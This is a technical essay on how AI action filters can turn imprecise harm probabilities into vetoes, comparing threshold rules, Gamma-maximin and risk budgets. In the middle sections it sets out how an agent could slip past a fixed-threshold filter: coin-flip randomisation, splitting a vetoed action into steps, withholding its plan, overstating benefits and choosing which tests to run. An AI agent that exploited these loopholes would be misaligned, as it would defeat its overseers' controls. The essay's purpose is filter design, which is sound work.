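# Decision rules under imprecise probability for vetoing AI actions

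## Action filters and sets of probabilities

An action filter is a procedure that examines an AI system's proposed action before the system takes it, then permits the action, vetoes it or leaves it undecided. Filters are appealing because nobody can test a capable system in every situation it may meet, but it may be possible to estimate how likely one action is to cause harm at one moment. Often the best available estimate is a range, because the evidence fits several accounts of the world that imply different probabilities of harm. The filter then needs a rule for turning the range into a verdict. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked on this problem since about the 1950s, under the heading of decision-making with imprecise probabilities, and have proposed conflicting rules.

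### What a filter takes in and puts out

Such filters appear under several names in two research agendas, Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, define a guardrail as an algorithm that determines whether a possible action is admissible given its context, such as the current state and history. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, uses "gatekeeper" for a larger workflow with such a check at its core. The corresponding part in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is a verifier, which uses a model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe.

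*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, provides a simple working example of an action filter. The filter receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and a candidate action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Allowed actions are executed. If an action is labelled unrelated or unsafe, it is not executed, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action from the same state.

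Any filter that works with probabilities also needs a harm event, a statement about the world that will turn out true or false. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) let the designers define this event, since what counts as harm is a normative question. One of their examples is that the deployed system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down.

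The last ingredient is the null action, which is whatever happens if the filter vetoes the proposal. It often amounts to doing nothing, but a veto still selects an option with its own consequences. In the 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues, the null action is to return a "noprediction" symbol instead of an answer, and the filter assesses how much an answer would raise the probability of harm above its level under abstention. They point out that this assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option. Where abstaining carries its own risks, the threshold needs separate analysis, and an agent that acts in the world needs a conservative default action. A controller that balances an electricity grid, for instance, cannot just stop. Dalrymple therefore asks for a backup policy that performs the task less well but satisfies the safety specification in a wider variety of situations. In *Safeguarded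 AI*, the later thesis of the same programme, Ammann (2026) gives the example of a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual".

### Theories, posteriors and credal sets

Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a folder of old log files from a company's server, and the harm event is the permanent loss of customer data. The probability of harm is 0.0005 if nothing uses the files any more, but 0.02 if a nightly backup job still reads them. These two possibilities are the core of two theories, the idle-files theory and the backup theory. A theory here is a complete probabilistic hypothesis about the world that assigns every action a probability of harm.

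A Bayesian starts from a prior probability for each theory and multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that theory. The products, once rescaled to sum to one, are the posterior probabilities. Let both theories start at 0.5, and let a month of server records be 49 times likelier if the files are idle. The posterior probability is then 0.98 for the idle-files theory and 0.02 for the backup theory. Averaging the two harm probabilities with these weights gives a single number, the posterior predictive probability of harm:

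0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00089

That number depends on the even prior, which had no particular justification. If the company's engineers could equally well defend any prior between 0.2 and 0.8 for the backup theory, the same records would give that theory a posterior probability between about 0.005 and 0.075. The probability of harm would then be between about 0.0006 and 0.0020. This calculation follows the usual method for updating a set of distributions, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), which is to condition each distribution on the new evidence separately and keep all the results. The range of priors still produces a range of posteriors, though in this case a much narrower one.

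The credal set is the set of probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise distribution and only the committee as a whole represents the state of belief. Writers usually assume the set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

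Every distribution in the credal set gives an action an expected value. The smallest is the action's lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation. For the harm event, the corresponding bounds are the lower and upper probabilities of harm, 0.0006 and 0.0020 in the calculation above. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so the extremes occur at corners of the set, and in a finite problem a linear program can find them, as Troffaes (2007) notes in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. The upper probability of harm equals one minus the lower probability of no harm, so an action is at least 99.9 per cent safe under every distribution exactly when its upper probability of harm is at most 0.001. The worst case is the lower expectation for an action's value but the upper probability for harm.

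A set of probabilities is harder to use than a single number, but it preserves the difference between knowing a proportion and guessing it. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, while the probability of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds. A person who assigns one third to blue as well loses that distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders and opponents of precise probabilities both regard them as an idealisation. Defenders hold that real agents lack them only because of limits on computation and self-knowledge. Opponents hold that even an agent without such limits might lack them, and perhaps ought to, when its evidence is poor. If the defenders are right, more computing power should shrink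 a filter's range of harm probabilities to a point, whereas if their opponents are right, the filter may have to wait for more evidence.

### One range, several verdicts

Now suppose the evidence is even weaker and gives no basis for weighting one theory against the other. The credal set then contains every mixture of the two theories, and the probability of harm ranges from 0.0005 to 0.02. Suppose also that the caution threshold C is 0.001, where C is the probability of harm above which the filter vetoes an action.

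Averaging requires someone to choose weights. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, the average is 0.00089, as before, and the filter permits the deletion. With 0.95 and 0.05, it is about 0.0015, and the filter vetoes the deletion. The decision changes once the weight on the backup theory passes roughly 2.6 per cent, and few people could use the server records to defend a weight just above that figure over one just below it. Taking the worst case avoids the need for weights. The upper probability of harm is twenty times the limit, so the filter vetoes the deletion. A filter could instead permit an action only if every distribution puts the probability of harm at or below the limit, and veto it only if every distribution puts it above. Here the range runs from below 0.001 to above it, so the deletion stays undecided.

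Bengio and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference between averaging forecasts and using the worst case with a committee of wise people. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging their harm forecasts amounts to a vote with equal weights, which works well enough if the majority agrees with the correct member. If that member is in the minority, the vote can approve a dangerous action. Acting on the highest forecast removes this danger, because it can never be lower than the correct one.

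The guarantee holds only if the set of theories includes the correct one, and a single eccentric theory in the set can block every action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because some simple theories may fit even a very large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Since theories differ in credibility, they propose taking account of each theory's posterior probability, which brings back some of the dependence on priors that using the worst case seemed to avoid.

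The same difficulty arises without a threshold, when the only aim is to do as well as possible. Troffaes considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and several bets on it. One pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The bet on tails has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 2/5, the mixed bet is best between 2/5 and 2/3, and the bet on heads is best above 2/3. All three regions overlap the range that the evidence allows, so maximising expected value doesn't determine which bet to take until someone picks a probability, and that choice would be arbitrary.

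### Where the rules come from

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s onward, beginning with *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). He held that it is sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement, and that this need not come from being unclear about one's own state of mind (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set. Gamma-maximin chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Its best-known foundation is a 1989 derivation by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler from conditions on a person's preferences. The statistician Peter Walley named maximality in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, although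 others had studied the rule earlier under different names. Maximality rejects an option only if one particular alternative has higher expected value under every distribution. Interval dominance has a stricter condition for rejection, which is that the option's upper expectation must be below the lower expectation of some alternative. Troffaes cites Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini for that rule.

All four rules reduce to maximising expected value when the credal set contains a single distribution, so they differ only in how they handle sets with more than one.

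### Single actions and menus

All four are choice rules, which take a menu of options and return the one or more that survive comparison with the others. A filter instead receives a single action, usually from another system with its own objectives, and must pass or block it. *OSGuard* works this way. *SAGE* (2026), a guardrail design for generative models, is closer to a choice rule. It scores each of five responses, ranging from a normal answer through refusal to activating an incident process, by its largest expected loss over a set of posteriors.

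A choice rule becomes a filter when a designer applies it to a menu of actions. The smallest usable menu contains the proposed action and the null action. The filter vetoes the proposed action if the rule rejects it, permits it if the rule rejects the null action, and leaves it undecided if the rule rejects neither. The designer could also put every action open to the AI system on the menu, including ones it has not proposed. This can change the verdict, because an action that compares well with doing nothing may compare badly with a better way of achieving the same end.

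In the experiments of Bengio and colleagues, the agent has ten actions to choose from at each step. The filter removes the actions it rejects, and the agent draws from the rest. If the filter rejects all ten, the episode ends. The filter does not rank the actions it allows, and it leaves the pursuit of reward to the agent.

### The repair example

A small decision problem lets us compare the rules on the same evidence. It adapts the first example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003), adding a fourth option to the original three.

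A maintenance agent knows that a machine has a fault in either part A or part B, but not both. The evidence shows only that the probability *p* that the fault is in A lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Repairing the faulty part is worth 1, and repairing the other part is worth 0. Waiting, the null action, is always worth 0.4. The agent can also repair A by a more expensive method, which is worth 0.1 less than the ordinary repair of A wherever the fault is. Repairing the wrong part counts as harm.

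The expected value of repairing A is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so its lower expectation is 0.25 and its upper expectation is 0.75. The expectations for the other options are calculated the same way.

| Option | Worth if fault is in A | Worth if fault is in B | Expected value | Lower and upper expectation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 1 | 0 | *p* | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
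| Repair B | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.4 | 0 |
| Repair A, costlier route | 0.9 | −0.1 | *p* − 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Both routes to repairing A have the same probability of harm, 1 − *p*, so the last column does not distinguish them. They differ in expected value, which the intervals show only in part. The costlier route's interval overlaps the ordinary repair's from 0.25 to 0.65, yet the costlier route is worse by exactly 0.1 at every value of *p*. Repairing A and repairing B have identical intervals, although the distribution that gives one its highest expected value gives the other its lowest. An interval shows the range of an option's expected value, but not how that value varies with the expected values of other options.

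## Rejecting an action when its expected harm exceeds a threshold

The simplest way to get one verdict from several theories is to average their forecasts into the posterior predictive probability of harm, and to veto the action if that number exceeds the caution threshold:

veto if Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory, data) > C

Bengio and colleagues call a filter that uses this rule a posterior predictive guardrail. In the log-file example, the average was 0.00089, so a filter with C = 0.001 permitted the deletion. The section on the Scientist AI guardrail covers their bandit experiment and a later version based on log-odds.

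The rule needs a precise prior, and the engineers in that example had no good reason to pick one prior over another. A precise prior also means that the rule never leaves an action undecided and, with a suitable C, agrees with expected utility maximisation, the standard theory of rational choice.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an action brings a benefit *b*, harm would cause a loss *L*, and the null action has a utility of 0. If *p* is the probability of harm, the action's expected utility is *b* − *pL*, which is positive when *p* is below the break-even probability, *b*/*L*. With *b* = 1 and *L* = 1,000, the break-even probability is 0.001, the value of C in the log-file example.

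With those figures, the deletion has an expected utility of 1 − 0.00089 × 1,000 = 0.11. Calculating the expected utility under each theory and then averaging gives the same answer. The deletion gains 0.5 if the idle-files theory is correct and loses 19 if the backup theory is correct, and 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 19 = 0.11. Expected utility is linear in the probability of harm, so for a single decision, a designer who accepts the weights can average the forecasts first without changing the result.

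If harm also eliminates the benefit, the break-even probability becomes *b*/(*b* + *L*), or 1/1,001 here. If the null action also carries risk, *p* should be the increase in risk over the null action.

A fixed C maximises expected utility only if *b*/*L* is the same for every action the filter checks. Consider an action with a benefit of 10, a possible loss of 1,000 and a harm probability of 0.005. Its expected utility is 5, but a filter with C = 0.001 vetoes it. Another action has a benefit of 1, a possible loss of 100,000 and a harm probability of 0.0005. The same filter permits it, although its expected utility is −49. One threshold cannot suit both a routine file operation and a change to a hospital's drug records unless the harm event covers only losses of similar size and the benefits are also similar.

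Engineers have used a closely related rule for decades in systems that recognise patterns, such as handwritten characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the optimum rule for a system that can decline to classify an input. In the usual formulation, a wrong label carries a loss of 1, a correct label carries no loss and declining carries a loss of *c*. The system should decline when its best label has a probability of error above *c*. In an action filter, issuing the label corresponds to the proposed action and declining corresponds to the null action. Issuing the label avoids a loss of *c* but risks a loss of 1, so the break-even probability of error is *c*.

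With two possible labels, the system issues the positive label if its probability is above 1 − *c*, issues the negative label if that probability is below *c*, and declines to issue either in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system therefore needs to know only which of these ranges the probability falls in, not its exact value. If *c* is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to the positive label. An action filter likewise needs an accurate forecast only when the expected harm is near C. But Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. When they contain errors, a single threshold may no longer give the best trade-off between mistakes and refusals.

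### The repair example

To apply the rule to the repair example, the designer must replace the range from 0.25 to 0.75 with a single probability that the fault is in part A. If that probability is 0.6 and the threshold C is 0.5, the filter vetoes repairing B, which has a harm probability of 0.6. Repairing A has a harm probability of 0.4 by either route, so the filter allows both routes, even though one is worse than the other by 0.1 wherever the fault is. The filter checks only for harm, so it leaves the choice between the two routes to the agent.

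The verdicts depend heavily on the 0.6. If the designer had chosen 0.45, which the evidence allows just as well, the filter would have permitted repairing B and vetoed both routes to repairing A.

The example also shows that a fixed C can differ from the break-even probability of harm. Waiting is worth 0.4, so a successful ordinary repair gains 0.6 over waiting, and repairing the wrong part is worth 1 less than repairing the right one. The break-even probability is therefore 0.6 for an ordinary repair, but 0.5 for the costlier route. A threshold of 0.5 is right for the costlier route and too strict for the others. When the probability of harm from repairing B is 0.6, the repair is worth the same as waiting, so vetoing it loses nothing. If that probability were 0.55, the filter would still veto the repair, even though it would be worth 0.45, compared with 0.4 for waiting.

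### When free evidence makes things worse

A designer may set the threshold C below the break-even probability to leave a margin of safety, but a free test can then lower the expected value of following the filter. Suppose an action has benefit *b* = 1 and possible loss *L* = 5, so the break-even probability of harm is 0.2, and let C be 0.1. If the probability of harm is 0.08, the filter permits the action, which has an expected value of 1 − 0.08 × 5 = 0.6. Now suppose a free test will move that probability to 0.15 or 0.01, with equal chance. The filter vetoes the action at 0.15, which yields 0, and permits it at 0.01, which yields an expected 0.95, so the expected value with the test is 0.475.

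| Test result | Probability of harm | Value if permitted | Verdict | Value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.15 | 0.25 | Veto | 0 |
| Good | 0.01 | 0.95 | Permit | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.6 | | 0.475 |

The test lowers expected utility from 0.6 to 0.475. All of the loss comes from the bad result, after which the filter vetoes an action whose expected utility is still 0.25. If C were 0.2, the filter would permit the action after either result, so the test would make no difference.

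This cannot happen to someone who simply maximises expected utility, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces similar results to Frank Ramsey, Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. For each act *j* and each possible test result *k*, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the act's expected utility given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. A person who skips the test must choose one act for all results, and gets the largest value of Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*) that any single act offers. A person who takes the test can choose the best act for each result separately:

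Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*)

The left side can't be smaller, because the person can still choose the same act after every result. The proof assumes that the test uses no resources, does not influence the events in question, and leaves the person free to take the best act afterwards. A filter with C below break-even violates the last assumption.

The same problem caused a long dispute in operations research. In chance-constrained programming, a planner looks for the cheapest plan that meets a requirement with at least a stated probability. A veto on actions whose probability of harm exceeds C is a constraint of this type. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which an imperfect test had negative value and perfect information had an even lower value.

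A variation on the free-test example reproduces Blau's ordering. Suppose the agent's objective counts only the benefit of 1, and harm affects the agent only by triggering the filter. Without a test, the filter permits the action at a harm probability of 0.08, and the agent gets 1. A partial test that detects a quarter of the harmful cases, with no false alarms, triggers a veto 2 per cent of the time. In the other 98 per cent, the probability of harm falls to about 0.06 and the filter permits the action, so the agent's average benefit across all cases is 0.98. Perfect information triggers a veto in all the harmful cases, 8 per cent of the total, and reduces the average to 0.92. The agent would therefore give up some of its benefit to prevent either test.

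Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They objected that Blau had only sketched how the example related to the wider contrast between Bayesian and classical statistics. Hogan, Morris and Thompson, in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the critics had analyzed their own example incorrectly. Jagannathan then showed that the anomaly in the value of information disappears once the planner has a utility function. LaValle, in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"*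 (1987), replied that adding a utility function changes the problem, so the result does not refute Blau. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, by Nau, reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

LaValle's point is the important one for filters, and later work on the safety of buildings and bridges explains why it holds. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) considers a manager who must by law repair a structure when its probability of failure is too high. An ordinary loss function can represent a ban that depends on the state of the world, by attaching an infinite loss to the forbidden combination of action and state, but it cannot represent a ban that depends on what the manager believes. Under a ban of the second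 kind, the manager may rationally avoid a free inspection. Pozzi and colleagues mention an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples to minimise the chance of contradicting a computer model that had predicted success. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to a series of decisions.

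The filter can also make weak evidence too valuable. In the example with *L* = 5 and *C* = 0.1, let the probability of harm be 0.101, so that the filter vetoes the action. A weak test that moves the probability to 0.099 or 0.103, with equal chance, gets the action through half the time and is worth about 0.25 to the agent. An agent that can choose its own tests therefore has reason to seek out weak ones when the probability is just above the threshold and to avoid them when it is just below.

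How serious this is depends on whose losses the figures represent. Suppose the designers set C at 0.1 because they put the loss from harm at 10, and the figure of 5 is only the agent's. By the designers' figures, the action is worth 0.2 without the test and 0.45 with it, so the test should be run. The problem is that the agent, which assigns a smaller loss to harm, decides whether to run it. Pozzi and colleagues discuss incentives and penalties that would bring a manager's losses into line with society's. A filter's designers can act more directly by running the tests themselves or making them compulsory. Neither remedy helps if C is below break-even by the designers' own figures. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that when beliefs are imprecise, free evidence can be unwelcome even without a threshold (see the section on Gamma-maximin).

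### Coin flips and split actions

In the log-file example with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the deletion had a harm probability of about 0.0015, and the filter vetoed it. Suppose the agent instead proposes to flip a coin and delete the files only if it lands heads. The probability of harm is then about 0.00074, and the filter permits the proposal. If the coin lands heads, the agent carries out the same deletion that the filter vetoed. Any action with a harm probability *p* above C can pass this way if the agent performs it with a probability of C/*p* or less.

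The filter can defend against this by checking the action after the coin lands, but only if the randomness is visible. If a script draws a random number while it runs, the filter has to check the whole script as a single action, before the number is drawn.

Splitting is harder to rule out, because agents have good reasons to work in steps. If the risk is proportional to the number of files, the agent can delete half of them today and half tomorrow, with a risk of about 0.00074 each time. Both deletions pass the filter, but together they carry almost the same risk as the single deletion it vetoed.

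The same problem is familiar to philosophers from ethical theories with absolute prohibitions. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what someone who holds that it is always wrong to punish an innocent person should do when guilt is uncertain. Forbidding any risk of injustice would end punishment, while forbidding only certain injustice would forbid almost nothing. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose risk exceeds a threshold. Two acts can then each be permissible whether or not the other is done, while doing both is forbidden because their combined risk exceeds the threshold. Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, that two rights don't make a wrong.

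The break-even rule avoids these problems because it compares risk with benefit. The full deletion, with a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of 1,000, has an expected utility of about −0.48. The coin-flip version has half the benefit and half the risk, so its expected utility is still negative, at about −0.24. Its break-even probability also halves, to 0.0005, and a filter using this figure would veto it. The same holds for each half of the split deletion, if deleting half the files brings half the benefit.

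If the threshold C is meant to reflect how much risk a given benefit justifies, then the threshold for a bundle of actions should rise with the bundle's total benefit, and Huemer's conflict disappears. If C is instead meant to limit risk regardless of benefit, the designer must specify what the limit applies to, because a limit on single steps does not limit the risk of a whole task.

### How permitted risks add up

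An agent may take thousands of actions a day. If each of 1,000 actions has an independent harm probability of 0.001, every one passes a filter with C = 0.001, but the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Bengio and colleagues give a similar calculation for their experiment, where 25 actions at 0.1 each would lead to harm in about 93 per cent of runs.

The probability that at least one action causes harm depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. Suppose the risk of 0.001 comes entirely from a theory with a posterior probability of 0.001, under which every action of this kind is harmful. Then either all 1,000 actions are harmful or none are, and the probability of harm stays at 0.001 however many the agent takes. The posterior predictive probability of harm from a single action is the same whether or not the risks are independent, so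 a filter that uses only that number treats both cases alike.

The log-file theories fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there are 1,000 such deletions on similar servers, with the same theory true of all of them and the outcomes otherwise independent. Treating each deletion as a separate risk of 0.00089 gives a 59 per cent chance of at least one loss. The correct calculation finds the chance under each theory first and then averages. That chance is about 39 per cent under the idle-files theory and practically 100 per cent under the backup theory, which makes about 41 per cent overall. Averaging the theories first gives the right answer for a single decision but not for a series.

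### Budgets, whole plans and variable thresholds

A cumulative budget can limit the total risk. The designer sets a maximum risk for a whole deployment, say 0.01, and the filter subtracts the harm probability of each action it permits. The chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the risks are independent, so the budget is guaranteed to limit the deployment's total risk if the forecasts are correct. Splitting an action no longer helps the agent get past the filter, since the filter subtracts the harm probability of every part.

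The guarantee makes the filter much stricter. A budget of 0.01 spread over 1,000 actions allows an average risk of 0.00001 per action, a hundredth of the earlier threshold. Routine actions that look harmless can use up the budget before an important action comes along, and the filter then vetoes every action that carries any risk. If the designers reset the budget or give each new task its own, risks accumulate across budgets as they did across actions.

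*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents built on large language models, takes accumulated risk into account without a strict budget. It can pass an action, block it or put it on hold. It holds an action when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over the preceding steps, and the hold triggers a conservative intervention. The aim is to stop the agent no later than the first dangerous step, with few false alarms on safe tasks.

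Another remedy is to have the filter review whole plans. A plan to delete the folder in two halves has a harm probability of about 0.0015, so the filter vetoes it as it would the single deletion. But an agent often can't state its full plan in advance, because later steps depend on what it finds, and an agent trying to get around the filter has a reason to withhold its plan. Plan review also requires forecasts many steps ahead.

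The third possibility is to vary the threshold with the stakes, by estimating *b* and *L* for each action and vetoing it when the probability of harm exceeds *b*/*L*. In machine learning, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses the corresponding version of Chow's rule, in which the cost of declining is a function *c*(*x*) of the input. If the estimates are right, varying the threshold removes the aversion to evidence and the loopholes for coin flips and split actions. But it also allows large risks for the sake of large benefits, which many designers would want a filter to prevent. In addition, the estimate of *b* will often come from the agent that proposes the action, which can get more proposals through by overstating it.

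A designer who can't measure benefits reliably is probably better off with a fixed cap and a cumulative budget, even though they block some useful actions. A variable threshold suits settings where a trustworthy party other than the agent can estimate the benefit and no single loss is catastrophic.

### When the forecast itself is unreliable

All these calculations take the probability of harm as given. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a fallible language model estimates that probability. Their study follows the design of *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. The *SafePred* paper reported safety gains, but also found that such guardrails are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of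 the safety policy they apply.

Zhao and colleagues compared agents working without forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast and were free to ignore it, and agents with a filter that checked each eligible action and sent blocked ones back for revision and a new check. They ran four models as agents on two benchmarks, HarnessAudit, which covers digital office work, and IS-Bench, which covers simulated household tasks. The table compares no forecast with the filter, on scales from 0 to 100. Safe success means that the agent completed the task safely, according to the benchmark.

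| Agent | Safety adherence, office work | Task completion, office work | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

On office work, the filter improved safety adherence for all four agents but usually reduced the number of tasks they completed. On household tasks, safe success rose only for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Compared with working without forecasts, filtering used 6.3 times as many tokens on office work and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

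Optional forecasts were much less effective. On office work, they lowered safety adherence for two agents and raised it slightly for the other two. The agents asked for a forecast in 25 to 47 per cent of office tasks and usually changed their action afterwards, but the change made an unsafe action safe in at most 20 per cent of cases. In one task, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish a document and did no further checking. These results favour a binding veto over optional forecasts, at least for office work.

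The researchers also tested seven models as forecasters on recorded tasks, up to six actions ahead for office work and three for household tasks. Overall accuracy was often high because most actions were harmless, but the forecasters missed many of the risky ones. Several detected a much smaller share of the risks beyond the immediate action. These misses weaken the review of whole plans, which depends on longer forecasts. They also weaken a cumulative budget, because a missed risk isn't counted against it.

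In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-27B on office work, Zhao and colleagues reversed every forecast, so that risky actions looked safe and safe ones looked risky. Safety adherence rose from 85.1 with normal forecasts to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A filter that blocks most ordinary work can score well on safety because the agent does so little, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

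Replacing only the explanation with irrelevant text raised safety adherence by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents do not really use the content of the forecasts. The result is weaker evidence about the filter, because the filter could still act on the forecaster's original judgement of whether the action was risky.

They also replaced the forecast with a trial run, running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checking the result against the safety rules. Safety adherence was 84.7 and task completion 78.3, both slightly below the scores with ordinary forecasts. The trial runs gave the filter reliable evidence about each action on its own, but violations still occurred later in the same tasks.

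## Gamma-maximin: judging an action by its worst plausible expectation

Gamma-maximin ranks actions only by their lower expectations and chooses the action with the highest one. It therefore doesn't need weights on the theories, as a filter that averages them does. Gamma is the traditional symbol for the set of distributions. Statisticians who count losses instead of gains call the same rule Gamma-minimax.

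### From a lower expectation to a threshold

Against a null action worth 0, an action with benefit *b*, possible loss *L* and a probability of harm *p* is worth *b* − *pL*, as before. Its worst case over the credal set therefore comes from the upper probability of harm:

lower expectation = *b* − (upper probability of harm) × *L*

This is positive exactly when the upper probability of harm is below the break-even probability, *b*/*L*. So if C equals *b*/*L*, Gamma-maximin vetoes the action whenever any plausible theory assigns harm a probability above C. The filter can check the theories one at a time, because a mixture never assigns harm a higher probability than the worst theory in it does.

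In the log-file example, the upper probability of harm across the defensible priors was 0.0020. The lower expectation of the deletion is therefore 1 − 0.0020 × 1,000 = −1, so Gamma-maximin vetoes it, although the posterior predictive rule permitted it.

The equivalence fails if the theories disagree about the benefit as well as the harm, because the theory with the highest probability of harm may then not have the lowest expected value. It also fails if they disagree about the null action. Suppose the operator of an electricity grid can cut power to one district, at negligible cost, or do nothing. One theory puts the probability of a wider blackout at 1 per cent with the cut and 10 per cent without it. Another puts it at 9 per cent with the cut and zero without it. Gamma-maximin compares the worst case of each option, 9 per cent against 10, and permits the cut. A filter that vetoes an action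 if any theory predicts a large rise in risk over the null action would veto the cut, because the second theory predicts a rise of nine percentage points.

### The repair example

Gamma-maximin selects waiting, whose lower expectation is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for either ordinary repair. It also ranks the costlier route below the ordinary one, which a threshold on harm alone could not do. Schervish and colleagues point out that the rule's ranking of options does not depend on which others are available. This suits a filter that evaluates one proposal at a time, because adding options cannot reverse the order of the proposed action and the null action. The rule decides every case except exact ties.

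Yet no value of *p* makes waiting the best option. One of the two ordinary repairs is worth at least 0.5, whatever the probability that the fault is in A. The rule selects waiting because the two repairs have their bad cases at opposite ends of the range.

A coin flip removes both bad cases. If the agent repairs A on heads and B on tails, its expected value is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = 0.5 at every value of *p*. Gamma-maximin therefore ranks the coin flip above waiting. This coin flip hedges against not knowing *p*, unlike the one that got a vetoed deletion past a fixed threshold. But if the filter checks again after the coin lands, the chosen repair's lower expectation is again 0.25, and the filter vetoes it.

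The credal set also has to include its boundary. Schervish and colleagues change the range so that *p* is strictly above 0.4. Repairing A is then better than waiting for every distribution in the set, but both have a worst case of 0.4 in the limit, so the rule ranks them equally.

### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 derivation concerns preferences among acts, where an act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. Several of their conditions are also part of expected utility theory. A person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive. Slight changes in the odds do not cause jumps in preference. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

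Two further conditions, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, distinguish the rule. Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change the person's preference between them. Uncertainty aversion requires that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, as with the coin flip between the repairs. Anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if by Gamma-maximin, with some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions.

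The theorem gives a filter's designer less support than it may seem to. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive a set of probabilities from a person's preferences, so the set may reflect that person's dislike of uncertainty as well as the evidence. A designer starts instead with a set that the evidence supports, and the theorem doesn't require taking the minimum over that set.

Expected utility theory has a stronger condition, independence, which requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with any third act, not only with a sure outcome. Gamma-maximin violates it. In the repair example, the rule is indifferent between repairing A and repairing B, but not once each is mixed half and half with repairing B. The first mixture is the coin flip, whose lower expectation is 0.5, while the second is still repairing B, whose lower expectation is 0.25.

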